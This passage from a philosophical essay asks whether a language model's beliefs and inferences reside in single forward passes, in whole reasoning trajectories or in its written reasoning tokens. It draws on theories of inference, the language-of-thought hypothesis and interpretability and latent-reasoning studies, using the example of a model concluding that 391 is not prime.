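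The two tests can also give different results. A post on the Brains blog, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the example of someone who can consciously judge that a rule of syntax holds but doesn't draw the conclusion about Chomsky. A model might similarly confirm that 17 × 23 = 391 and still list 391 as prime. This wouldn't necessarily show that the model lacks the belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states behind what people say and the states behind their other behaviour both meet such standards imperfectly, and are equally good candidates for belief.

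Stich also includes conscious experience in his account of access. If it is essential, a model without experiences has no beliefs at any scale, from a single pass to a whole trajectory. But Drayson points out that we credit English speakers with knowing how to order adjectives, as in "cute old purple house", although most of them are unaware of doing it. Asking what the model can report is more useful for comparing passes with trajectories than asking whether it is conscious.

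A state may also take part in an inference without being a belief. Gilbert Harman argued that the inference involved in perception begins with the stimulation of the retina, and that we have some reason to call even these stimulations beliefs because we use them as we use beliefs. Stich agrees that inference may begin that early, but concludes that it can relate states that aren't beliefs. If Stich is right, finding something like inference among the layers of a single pass wouldn't show that the pass contains beliefs.

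### The missing subject

The analogy also assumes that something corresponds to the person. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova raises a doubt about this while discussing introspection, the ability to know one's own mental states from the inside. She criticizes François Kammerer and Keith Frankish's account, on which a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. She thinks this account leaves out the subject, because introspection gives self-knowledge, which requires someone who has the mental states and represents them as their own.

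Zakharova argues that introspection takes time and therefore needs a subject that persists. Like Birch, she doubts that a chatbot provides one, since different data centres may handle different steps of a conversation. Derek Parfit held that a person persists through connections such as memories and lasting beliefs, if these have the right kind of cause. Zakharova thinks a conversation history that the model rereads at each step is more like an external memory store than a connection of this kind.

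This is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot persists as a person does. But the concept that Gurnee and colleagues planted never appeared in the written record, so some connections between passes are internal. These connections fall far short of a person's memories and lasting concerns.

Another of Zakharova's arguments concerns mistakes about whose state is being reported. Someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had asked a model to write a passage and then estimate its own temperature, a setting that affects how predictable its text is. Zakharova replies that the model could have made the same estimate from another model's text. She compares it to a person who reads her own paragraph about elephants and infers from its confused style that its author was anxious. This objection to the temperature experiment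 is convincing, but it applies less easily to reports of planted concepts, which nobody could make by reading the text.

She also argues that controlling oneself by monitoring one's own states isn't enough for introspection. The thermostats in a smart heating system can monitor every room, adjust the temperature and send reports to the owner's phone, but they don't introspect.

If Zakharova is right that there is no persisting subject, the passes resemble brain events that don't belong to anyone. This would undermine the analogy without making the passes believers. However, she acknowledges that someone might think a subject could exist for only a single forward pass and still introspect. On that view, the pass would be the subject, and comparing it to a brain event would be wrong.

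Zakharova's argument is about introspection, and belief seems to require less than introspection does. A dog can believe that its bowl is full without representing that belief as its own. She allows that language models may have rich internal representations even if they can't introspect. So even if a conversation or a chatbot lacks the kind of subject she is looking for, it could still be the thing that believes 391 is not prime.

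## What makes a series of steps an inference

Even if the conversation or the chatbot believes that 391 is not prime, the trajectory might be a better candidate for what makes the inference behind that belief, because the premise and the conclusion come from different passes. Whether the inference takes more than one pass depends on what has to happen between a premise and a conclusion, and some philosophers require much more than others.

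### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) proposes a taking condition, on which people who infer something must take their premises to support their conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that. Suppose someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Having these thoughts in this order isn't enough for inference, because unrelated thoughts also follow one another. It isn't enough for the earlier thoughts to cause the later one either. Boghossian imagines a depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The depressive doesn't infer the second thought from the first, because he doesn't take the first to support the second.

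The condition also explains why some leaps don't seem to be inferences. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but nobody could infer it directly from them, because no ordinary person can see that the axioms support it without going through a proof. A network that went straight from the numeral 391 to "not prime" might be making a small leap of this kind.

It is hard to say what "taking" is. If it is a further belief, it leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose someone believes that 17 × 23 = 391, and takes this to support the conclusion by also believing:

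> (A) If 17 × 23 = 391, then 391 is not prime.

If (A) is another premise, the reasoner now has to take the product and (A) together to support the conclusion, which calls for a further belief:

> (B) If 17 × 23 = 391 and (A) is true, then 391 is not prime.

The same demand applies to (B), so the reasoner never reaches the conclusion. In Carroll's story, a tortoise keeps making this demand, and Achilles keeps adding premises to a notebook. Boghossian considers treating (A) as a background belief instead of a premise. But the difference is that a reasoner bases the conclusion on a premise, and the account was supposed to explain basing.

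Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, gives two replies. Reasoners can see by intuition, without an inference, that simple premises support a conclusion. They also don't need an inference to act on what they see. A tennis player who intends to play a backhand whenever the ball comes to her left doesn't have to reason from that intention before each stroke. Boghossian thinks the taking is tacit in quick, everyday inferences, much as people follow the rules for operating a phone long after they have stopped thinking about them.

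The tennis example shows that a general state can guide behaviour without a further inference, but if tacit guidance is enough, it is unclear what taking adds to simply being built to reason in a certain way. Other philosophers give up the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that treating the processes as subpersonal wouldn't help as long as the condition stands, and concludes that we should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that takings can't plausibly explain all the knowledge that we ordinarily think we get by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test, which is whether an account explains why it would be absurd to conclude something from a premise while denying that the premise supports it, as in "17 × 23 = 391, so 391 is not prime, but the product is no reason to think so".

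Boghossian would deny that either the pass or the trajectory infers anything. He is interested in inferences for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and he says that we hold at most a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for its reasoning. This requirement excludes all machines, so it can't help us choose between the pass and the trajectory.

Responsibility aside, the taking condition favours something larger than a pass. Boghossian asks what else "so" before a conclusion could signify than that the reasoner takes the premises to justify it. But a model might write "So" only because such sentences often begin that way. It would be better evidence of taking if the model withdrew the conclusion when someone showed that the multiplication was wrong, and could explain what the product has to do with being prime. These responses take many passes. A single pass can process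 the equation in the text and may represent its bearing on whether 391 is prime, but Boghossian also requires that the reasoner aim to work out what it has reason to believe. It is hard to see how a pass could have that aim, since it has no dispositions of its own.

### Rules that the reasoner doesn't represent

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, stop Carroll's regress by denying that reasoners have to represent their basic rules. On their account, a rule is built into a system if the system, whenever it forms a representation that fits the rule's "if" part, also forms one that fits its "then" part, unless something interferes. A bare inferential transition is a step from one state to another that meets three conditions:

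- Both states have parts arranged somewhat like the words of a sentence.
- A built-in rule leads from one to the other because of how those parts are arranged.
- No other factor is responsible for the step.

The step from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q" can meet these conditions whatever p and q are about. It doesn't have to be conscious. In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, people saw a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made them quicker to process q. When they briefly saw q instead, they were no quicker to process p. If p and q were merely associated, seeing either one should have made people quicker to process the other.

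Associations and inferences also change in different ways. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that an elaborate prank has misled them, will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But learning this doesn't break the association between bananas and yellow, which weakens only when the two repeatedly occur apart.

The form of the step from "17 × 23 = 391" to "391 is not prime" doesn't by itself make the step valid, and the same is true of the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count the step about apples as an inference only if the thinker also has and uses the thought that red things are coloured. The model would similarly need to represent that a product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is not prime. The trace doesn't state this, so the activations would have to represent it. If they do, the whole transition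 could happen within the first pass that has the complete equation available. Otherwise, the model may only have learned that "not prime" tends to follow a factorization.

An invented word could help to show whether a model is using a definition or repeating an association it learned in training. Suppose the prompt defines a "dunly" number as one that is not the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, and the model then concludes from 17 × 23 = 391 that 391 is not dunly. It can't have learned to associate factorizations with "dunly" in training, so this would be some evidence that it uses the definition.

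Engineers use "architecture" to mean a network's arrangement of layers, which training doesn't change. Training could still build a rule into a network in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, because they care only about how the system would move from one representation to another. They regard such a rule as an implicit form of taking the premises to support the conclusion. Explicit taking requires a disposition to think "this, therefore that". A logician who rejects the rule "p, and if p then q, so q" may still follow it automatically, but she isn't disposed to endorse the step. A model could show that it endorses the step about 391 only by producing more text, so the evidence of explicit taking would come from later passes even if the inference took only one pass.

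### General procedures and the lower bound

The requirement of sentence-like structure is hard for a network that computes with vectors to meet. Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* draws a broader distinction that doesn't depend on such structure. As Millière and Buckner explain, a content-specific computation is valid only because of the particular contents it connects, as when a network maps certain patterns of pixels to the label "dog". A computation that is not content-specific applies the same procedure to different contents. Shea holds that human conceptual reasoning combines both kinds of computation, which have complementary strengths and weaknesses.

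The trace could contain both kinds. A model might have memorized that 391 is 17 × 23, and its "not prime" might come from the same memory. But if it reaches the same conclusion about products of numbers so large that nobody has ever written them down, it probably follows a general procedure. It could still carry out that step in one forward pass.

When a model searches for a divisor of 385, a single pass might retrieve the fact that 7 × 55 is 385, which is content-specific. Over the trajectory, the model picks a number, multiplies, checks the remainder and tries a larger number, and it could do the same with 391 or 551. The trajectory can therefore follow a general procedure even if many of its steps rely on memory, just as children do long multiplication with a memorized times table. On Shea's distinction, this is a good reason to look for some of the reasoning in the trajectory.

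Buckner proposes a still more permissive standard, a lower bound for inference meant to include animals without language. According to Millière and Buckner, it doesn't require sentence-like representations or logical rules. An animal can infer by using rich representations, such as mental maps, to sort things by similarity, and by following rules of thumb that work in its environment. To meet the standard, a language model must use general procedures that are sensitive to the structure of its vectors, rather than memorized pairs of inputs and outputs.

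Buckner's standard would count more of the trace as inference than one might expect. The number 391 resembles many primes because it is odd, doesn't end in 5 and isn't divisible by 3. If the model writes "391 looks prime" because its activations place 391 near familiar primes, that false first impression could be an inference made in a single pass. Boghossian could reply that the model hasn't worked anything out yet. Buckner's standard suits creatures that have to act on rough similarities, but similarity is a poor guide to whether a number is prime, so the model still has to divide.

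### Evidence of inference inside one pass

On the permissive accounts, whether single passes contain inferences is an empirical question. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a well-known example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without writing "Texas" first. It could have memorized the link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state and then its capital.

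To find out, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, whose units each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. They then traced which units contributed to which. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, and these combined with units for naming a capital to favour "Austin". To check this in the original model, they replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

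The change to "Sacramento" shows that the intermediate step affected the answer, and that the later step works for more than one state. This is good evidence, by Buckner's standard and probably by Shea's, that the model made a two-step inference in one pass. But the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which may be an association. The model seems to use both routes at once, so it may be a mistake to ask whether it infers the answer or remembers it.

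Millière and Buckner describe a study in which Wu and colleagues (2025) found a more general mechanism in a transformer they trained on simple programs. A program might set *a* to 5, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, and the network has to give the value of *c*. It must follow the chain from *c* to *b* to *a* and ignore any other assignments. The researchers edited activations at different points to see which ones the answer depended on. They found that certain attention heads passed information between positions according to the structure of the program, whatever the variables and values were. The network relied on shallow shortcuts early in training and developed the general method later.

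Millière and Buckner consider this a clear case of computation that is not content-specific. They leave open whether it is a bare inferential transition, because the vectors may not have sentence-like parts and the learned method may not be as robust as a built-in logical rule. The network also learned only this one task. In language models trained on ordinary text, G. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a circuit for syllogisms that works independently of their content. The model's knowledge of the world can override this circuit when the two conflict. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the model could have the rule and still give the wrong answer, because they treat a mistake as a performance error if another system interrupts the one that contains the rule.

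### What no single pass can do

A network with $L$ layers can carry out at most $L$ layers' worth of steps in a row within one pass. Stored keys and values don't lengthen this chain, but written tokens do, because they enter the next pass at the first layer. If the model writes $t$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from

$$L\quad\text{to}\quad L(t+1).$$

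For a network with 40 layers, 39 written tokens raise the limit from 40 to 1,600.

This matters for problems whose steps depend on one another. Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row and then lists $n$ rearrangements, and the model has to say where the first cup ends up. One shortcut is to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, or 10 for 1,000 rearrangements and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with the list, while the model's number of layers is fixed. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement only has to do one easy step at a time.

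Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, turned this idea into theorems. Millière and Buckner cite them for the claim that some serial problems are beyond any single pass. Computer scientists compare one pass of a fixed-depth transformer to a circuit that has the same number of layers however long the input is. Such circuits do many things in parallel but few in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps let a model solve more problems, and that the gain depends on how many steps it may write. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the length of the prompt, the model can solve problems like the one about cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of that length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues proved that $T$ written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with $T$ logic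 gates.

The theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer while the number of layers stays the same, so a large network could still solve the cup problem for every list up to a certain length. They also assume that the network's arithmetic has limited precision. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of digits grow slowly with the length of the text, and their limit on single passes then relies on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can. Li and colleagues also consider a fixed number of digits, for which the corresponding limit needs no conjecture. The positive results show that some setting of the weights would make good use of written steps, but they don't guarantee that training will find it.

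The results support the claim that, for a given network, some chains of dependent steps are too long for any single pass. If the model works through such a chain in writing, that inference exists only across passes. The results don't show that the inference about 391 needs several passes, because a network could store whether each number below 1,000 is prime, and one with enough layers could try several divisors in parallel.

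A single pass may also contain inference. In the cup problem, a pass may use the last written order and the next rearrangement to work out where a cup goes. If that counts as a small inference, the long inference contains many small ones, just as a proof contains many steps. Passes are limited in how long a chain of steps they can carry out, but the chains in the studies of Dallas and of variables are short enough to fit. The theorems also give no reason to choose the trajectory over the conversation as the unit of inference. A model could work through half of the rearrangements in one answer and the rest in the next, and the complete inference would then span two trajectories.

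All this assumes that the written steps help to produce the answer, which they don't always do.

### Whether prediction rules out reasoning

A sceptic can accept the theorems and still deny that anything in a language model reasons. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes a text of limited length and returns a probability for each possible next token. He writes $\kappa_\theta$ for the kernel of a model with weights $\theta$. If $x$ contains some premises and $y$ is the conclusion that follows from them by a logical rule $r$, the model respects the rule to the extent that

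$$\kappa_\theta(y\mid x)\ge 1-\delta_r$$

for a small $\delta_r$. A perfect reasoner would have $\delta_r=0$. It would also give nearly the same predictions when someone rewords the premises without changing their logic.

Højer points out that training doesn't enforce either property. It makes the model match the probabilities in its data, so the model is only as logical as the data. He concludes that apparent reasoning consists of statistical regularities, and recommends calling it "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalizing from a sample. Failures on easy problems support his case. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

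Millière and Buckner reject the general form of this argument as a "redescription fallacy". Developers first train a model to predict tokens, but that doesn't imply that predicting tokens is all it does. They usually train models further for other purposes, and a training objective doesn't fully describe the resulting system anyway. Wu and colleagues' network also learned by reducing its errors, and it learned a method for following assignments.

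Højer's mathematics doesn't settle the matter either. A program that applied the rules of logic perfectly to every text below a certain length would also be a Markov kernel, one that gave its conclusions a probability of 1. Calling a model a kernel describes which outputs go with which inputs but not how the model gets from one to the other, and all but the most behavioural accounts of inference are about that process. Højer is more convincing when he says that nothing guarantees a model's consistency, but the same is true of people. They are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism when they find its conclusion believable, and Lampinen and colleagues (2024), whom Millière and Buckner cite, found the same tendency in language models.

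Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend reasoning models without relying on their internal mechanisms. They accept that the models imitate people who think out loud, and that they lack understanding in any demanding sense. But they hold that a system carries out a brittle form of reasoning when it produces possible lines of reasoning, tests them, finds its own errors and tries again. This is plausible for arithmetic, since a simulated multiplication gives a real product. It is less convincing for reasoning about causes, where Kempt and Lavie acknowledge that models may go wrong because a case merely resembles a familiar one. On their account, a model reasons by producing and testing text. A single pass produces at most one token and cannot go back to correct it, so if the model reasons in this sense about 391, it does so over the trajectory.

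## Reasoning tokens as a language of thought

If a model reasons by producing and testing text, the text might carry its beliefs. By Fodor's definition, believing that 391 is not prime requires a symbol inside the believer that has this meaning and the causal role of a belief. Patterns of activations might be such symbols, but they are hard to find and read, unlike the written sentence "So 391 is not prime." If that sentence is the symbol, the vehicle of the belief is in the trajectory, because the model needed several passes to write it.

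### Fodor's mental language

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that we think in a mental language, often called Mentalese. Its words combine into sentences, and what a sentence means depends on its words and their arrangement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, someone has Mentalese sentences that mean "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale", and forms one that means "Moby Dick is a mammal". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares Mentalese to a computer's machine language, and it is distinct from English and every other language that people speak.

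One argument for Mentalese is that thought is productive. People can have thoughts that nobody has had before, such as wondering how many kilograms of citrus fruit go to Antarctic research stations each year. There also seems to be no longest thought, since anyone who can think about John's daughter can think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on. A finite mind could do this by repeatedly applying rules for combining a limited stock of words. The argument is weakened by its reliance on an idealized ability, since nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts.

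Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave another argument in 1988 that avoids this problem. Thought is systematic: anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. We would expect this if both thoughts were sentences made of the same parts. Inference shows a similar pattern. Someone who can conclude that it is cold from "it is cold and it is windy" can also conclude that Louise is late from "Louise is late and Abdel is waiting", presumably because the same operation takes the first half from any sentence of this form.

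Both arguments are inferences from what thinkers can do to a hidden structure in their thoughts. The structure of a reasoning trace is visible, since English is productive and systematic no matter who writes it, but it is unclear whether the model has the abilities that would normally go with that structure. For example, a model could write both "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" and still give the same answer each time when asked who picked up the phone.

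### The six marks

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, list six properties of languages of thought. The properties tend to occur together, but a language of thought may lack one or more of them. At first sight, the trace about 391 has all six:

| Mark | What it involves | In the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Complex symbols have separable parts | "391", "17", "prime" |
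| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same when its role changes | "391" is the subject of "391 is not prime" and the product in "17 × 23 = 391" |
| Predicate-argument structure | A predicate and its subject form something true or false | "prime" and "391" |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "if" and the like | "not" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Thoughts lead to others automatically because of their form | The step from the product to the conclusion |
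| Abstract content | Symbols can stand for what is hard to picture | "prime" |

The constituents are words and numerals, which don't always match tokens. A tokenizer might split "391" into "39" and "1", but "39" is no more a meaningful part of a sentence containing "391" than "Trenton has" is of "the candidate from Trenton has a toupee".

The presence of the word "not" in the trace doesn't show that the network uses it as negation. Psychologists face a similar problem with infants and animals. In one test, a reward is in one of two cups, and the child sees that one cup is empty. Choosing the other cup looks like the inference "A or B, not A, so B", but the child might simply avoid empty cups. A harder version uses two pairs of cups with a reward in each pair. After seeing one empty cup, a child who merely avoids it still has three to choose from, whereas a child who reasons by exclusion will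 pick the other cup in that pair. To test the "not" in the trace, researchers would need tasks on which a network that used the word as negation would do better than one that had only learned where it usually appears.

Inferential promiscuity also depends on what the system does with its sentences. The other marks, at least as the table applies them, are properties of the text, so a printed arithmetic book with the same lines would have them too. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues use the marks to infer the format of representations that nobody can see. We already expect English to have them, so we learn little about the network by finding them in its reasoning tokens.

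Lacking some marks of a language of thought might not matter much either. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that human cognition fits three of them poorly: discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators. If he is right, people have beliefs even though much of their thought is less like a sentence than the trace is.

### Sentences that cause other sentences

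A better reason to treat the trace as a language of thought is that its earlier tokens help to cause the later ones, as Fodor's inner symbols do. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe text generation in a way that fits this closely:

$$S_{k+1}=S_k\oplus\mathcal{M}(S_k).$$

Here $S_k$ is the text after $k$ cycles, $\mathcal{M}$ is the network together with the sampling step, and $\oplus$ appends the new token. Each token the system writes becomes part of the input to every later cycle. If the line "17 × 23 = 391" were missing, later cycles would have to do without the product or work it out again.

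The text a language model produces as it reasons is at least as much a part of its reasoning process as our memory is of ours, though one might object that the text is outside the model, like notes on paper. Levy and colleagues point out that people use notes to supplement their memory, whereas for a language model the tokens are the only thing that carries information from one cycle to the next. Stored keys and values add nothing that the software couldn't recompute from the tokens.

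The tokens might also provide an answer to an old objection to neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could model human thought only by implementing a conventional symbol-processing computer. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* returns to an alternative that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1988, in which a network runs a slow, serial "conscious rule interpreter" on top of its fast pattern matching. In a reasoning model, the pattern matching would happen within each pass, and the written sentences would provide the serial part. The model could then infer one sentence from another over the trajectory, even if nothing inside a pass resembled a sentence.

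### Tokens as computational state

Levy and colleagues themselves draw a different conclusion. They distinguish the reasoning tokens from the "reasoning text", which is what an English reader takes the tokens to mean, and propose studying the tokens as the state of a computation.

They compare a language model to someone whose memory resets every ten seconds while she solves a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, she can read the board and add one word. She would write down the results she would need later and leave out most of the calculation. She might also use abbreviations or a code of her own, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

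Their more exact example uses the Catalan numbers, which come up in many counting problems. The first is $C_0=1$, and the rest follow from

$$C_n=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}C_i\,C_{n-1-i}.$$

A program that appends one number to a list each cycle writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the first five numbers to compute the sixth, but the list leaves out the multiplications and additions, and a different method could have produced the same list. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well.

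The omissions don't count against the hypothesis that tokens are inner sentences. Someone can believe that 17 × 23 = 391 without any record of how she multiplied, and Fodor didn't require thinkers to represent all the rules they follow. The example even helps the hypothesis, because the program's list is a computational state and it is natural to say that it also represents Catalan numbers.

The possibility of a private code is more serious. A network that added 10 to every number would write "27 × 33 = 401" where we would write "17 × 23 = 391". A human reader would see a false equation, but the network would use it as a true one. The equation's content would depend on how the network writes and reads it, not on how we read it.

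The tokens could still be a language of thought in this case, since Fodor never required that language to be one that people speak. The code only makes it less reliable to infer what the model believes from what its sentences mean to us.

Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to write irrelevant traces still answered correctly, so a trace's function can differ from its ordinary meaning. But they think training on human text may make networks tend to use words in their ordinary senses, since an elaborate code would go against the training data or require extra computation. Their claim that text and state are "completely different kinds of entities" seems too strong, because the two will often have the same content if networks have this tendency.

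### A belief box for the trace

Even if the sentences in a trace have content, the model doesn't believe all of them. In Stephen Schiffer's image, only some of them are in its "belief box". The box can't be the context as a whole, because "391 looks prime" stays there after the division has refuted it. Traces also contain suppositions. A model might write:

> Suppose 391 is prime. Then 17 does not divide it. But 17 × 23 = 391. So 391 is not prime.

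The first sentence contributes to the reasoning, but it would be wrong to say that the model believes it.

Words such as "suppose" and "so" don't seem enough to determine which sentences are in the belief box, because they are also part of the text. A model could write "I am now certain that 391 is prime" as a line for a character. Adding "I really do accept the previous sentence" wouldn't help, since the model could write that for the character too.

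We could instead count only what the model says in its final answer. This would leave out "17 × 23 = 391" if the answer didn't repeat it, even though the conclusion depends on it. It would also include anything the model says while playing a role.

Looking at how later passes use a sentence is more promising. Researchers could stop the trace after "391 looks prime" and ask whether 391 coins can be divided into several equal piles of more than one coin. If the model answers no, but would answer yes without that sentence, it is using the sentence as a premise. They could then start the trace with "Suppose 391 is prime" and ask about real coins. A model that understood suppositions wouldn't rely on this one in its answer. A sentence would be in the box if the model used it as a premise for whatever question came up, and stopped when it found evidence against the sentence.

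On this test, "391 is prime" can be in the belief box in one trace and outside it in another, depending on the surrounding text and how the network processes it. So the tokens might carry the content, while whether the model believes it would depend on how the network is disposed to use those tokens in later passes.

Some systems use separate software to sort the sentences. Buckner describes Tree of Thoughts, in which a language model proposes several next steps, an evaluation step scores them, and a search procedure decides which to pursue. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to reach 24, the system succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 7.3 per cent for GPT-4 on its own. Discarded guesses no longer influence the search, whereas they might if they stayed in an ordinary trace. But this isn't quite a belief box, because the system selects steps only for being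 worth pursuing.

Written sentences also can't be the only vehicles. Fodor's slogan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", meaning that a belief can only affect reasoning if the thinker has a symbol for it. If the only symbols were written ones, a model that immediately answered "not prime" could not be acting on a belief about 391. Nor could Claude 3.5 Haiku have been acting on a belief about Texas when it inferred Austin from Dallas, since "Texas" was only in its activations. A representationalist who accepts tokens as vehicles should therefore accept some activations as well.

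### Inner speech as thought or as its expression

Philosophers disagree similarly about inner speech, the "little voice in the head". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023), some think it expresses thoughts, others that it helps us think, and others that it is sometimes thought itself. These views can be combined.

In 1996, Peter Carruthers counted inner speech as a kind of actual speech. In 2009 and 2018, he argued that it expresses beliefs and judgements but is not identical to them. On this later view, we first find out that we have a belief when we put it into words, aloud or silently. If reasoning traces work the same way, "So 391 is not prime" expresses a judgement already in the model's activations, and the vehicle of the belief is also in the activations.

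This can't be right about every trace as a whole. Some problems require more consecutive steps than one pass can carry out, so the model has no finished line of thought to express when it starts writing. Each token could still express what its own pass has worked out. José Luis Bermúdez similarly thinks that people can refine a thought while producing the words for it, although the completed words express a thought that exists by then.

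Wade Munroe describes a use of words in mental arithmetic that is closer to how a language model uses its tokens. Someone who has to carry a six may repeat "six" silently until she needs it. On the model of working memory that Munroe adopts, she stores only the sound of the word, so she has to interpret it as the number six before she can use it. The word is then essential to her reasoning, even though the sound she stores isn't the thought of the number.

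Tokens also need interpreting, since the model's layers change the vector for "391" depending on the earlier text. In the kind of computer Fodor had in mind, operations apply directly to symbols because of their form. A language model operates only on vectors between reading one token and writing the next. Someone who defends tokens as the symbols of thought could reply that neurons would also have to implement Mentalese. But by that comparison, patterns of vectors are better candidates than tokens for the symbols the model reasons with.

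The objection is weaker for stored beliefs, which also have to become active before they can affect what someone is thinking. In the most defensible version of the hypothesis, the written line "17 × 23 = 391" could be the vehicle of a stored belief, and the activations of a forward pass that uses it could be the vehicle of the occurrent belief.

Buckner gives inner speech a wider role. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young children talk to themselves because they haven't yet mastered conversation. Lev Vygotsky thought that this talk helps them solve problems and later becomes silent. A child learning to tie her shoes, for instance, may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to keep the steps in order. Buckner suggests using a language model as the inner speech of an agent that also has perception, memory and other faculties. He doubts that a language model on its own could be intelligent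 or rational.

One of his examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. A person asked it to move coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour. One component described the scene in English, a language model wrote a plan, such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl, and another component reported whether each step had succeeded. All three components wrote into the same text. They connect the words "yellow block" to an actual block, which weakens the worry that only human readers give the sentences meaning. The example also suggests that the believer, if there is one, is the whole robot, since no single component does all the work of writing the sentences, checking them and acting on them.

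In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) argues that natural language is a powerful medium of thought. He observes that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, and he thinks this is because language leaves out so much. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while fifteen seconds of low-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million. Having fewer irrelevant details makes it much easier to work out what follows. Rothschild adds that language models show that a system can learn to reason in a natural language without first having a language of thought, a possibility Fodor had dismissed. In a note from May 2026, he writes that reasoning models support his conclusions.

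His main evidence concerns what models learn from, and a model that answers immediately has learned from language too. This evidence therefore supports the claim that language supplies useful abstractions more than the claim that written tokens are the vehicles of thought. A network could also develop its own sentence-like code during training, even if it didn't start with one. Models often do better when they write out their steps, which is more direct evidence that tokens are the vehicles of thought, but it leaves open whether the steps have to be in words.

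### Models that reason in vectors

Two experimental methods, Coconut and CODI, train models to reason without writing. At each reasoning step, the model feeds its last layer's vector into the next pass instead of sampling a token. CODI first sends the vector through a small extra network. After a fixed number of these steps, the model answers in words. Coconut starts with a model that writes its reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with vectors. CODI trains one model to reason both in words and in vectors, and to have similar internal states just before the answer in either case.

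Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained and tested small models of both kinds, with six vector steps each. On arithmetic word problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate answer | 16.8 | 30.1 |
| Written steps | 41.6 | 59.4 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 35.7 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 |

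CODI came close to written reasoning or slightly surpassed it, while Coconut fell well short. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, both did better than written reasoning. With GPT-2 Small, for example, Coconut solved 98 per cent of the puzzles, while the model that wrote out its steps solved 74 per cent.

The vectors contributed almost nothing to the result on the puzzles, so it isn't good evidence that reasoning doesn't need words. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the vector steps short or left them out, the models nearly always gave the same answers to logic problems. They also trained models that could answer immediately, write their steps or use vectors, so that all three methods had the same training. On the logic problems, these models were as accurate when they answered immediately as when they used vectors, to within half a percentage point. On arithmetic, written steps were 3.5 to 29.3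 percentage points more accurate than vectors, and vectors had no consistent advantage over immediate answers.

The models in the table needed at least some of their vector steps for arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode them. For each vector, they listed the ten highest-scoring vocabulary items. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In one Coconut model, 30, 40 and 70 were the top items for three of the vectors, in that order.

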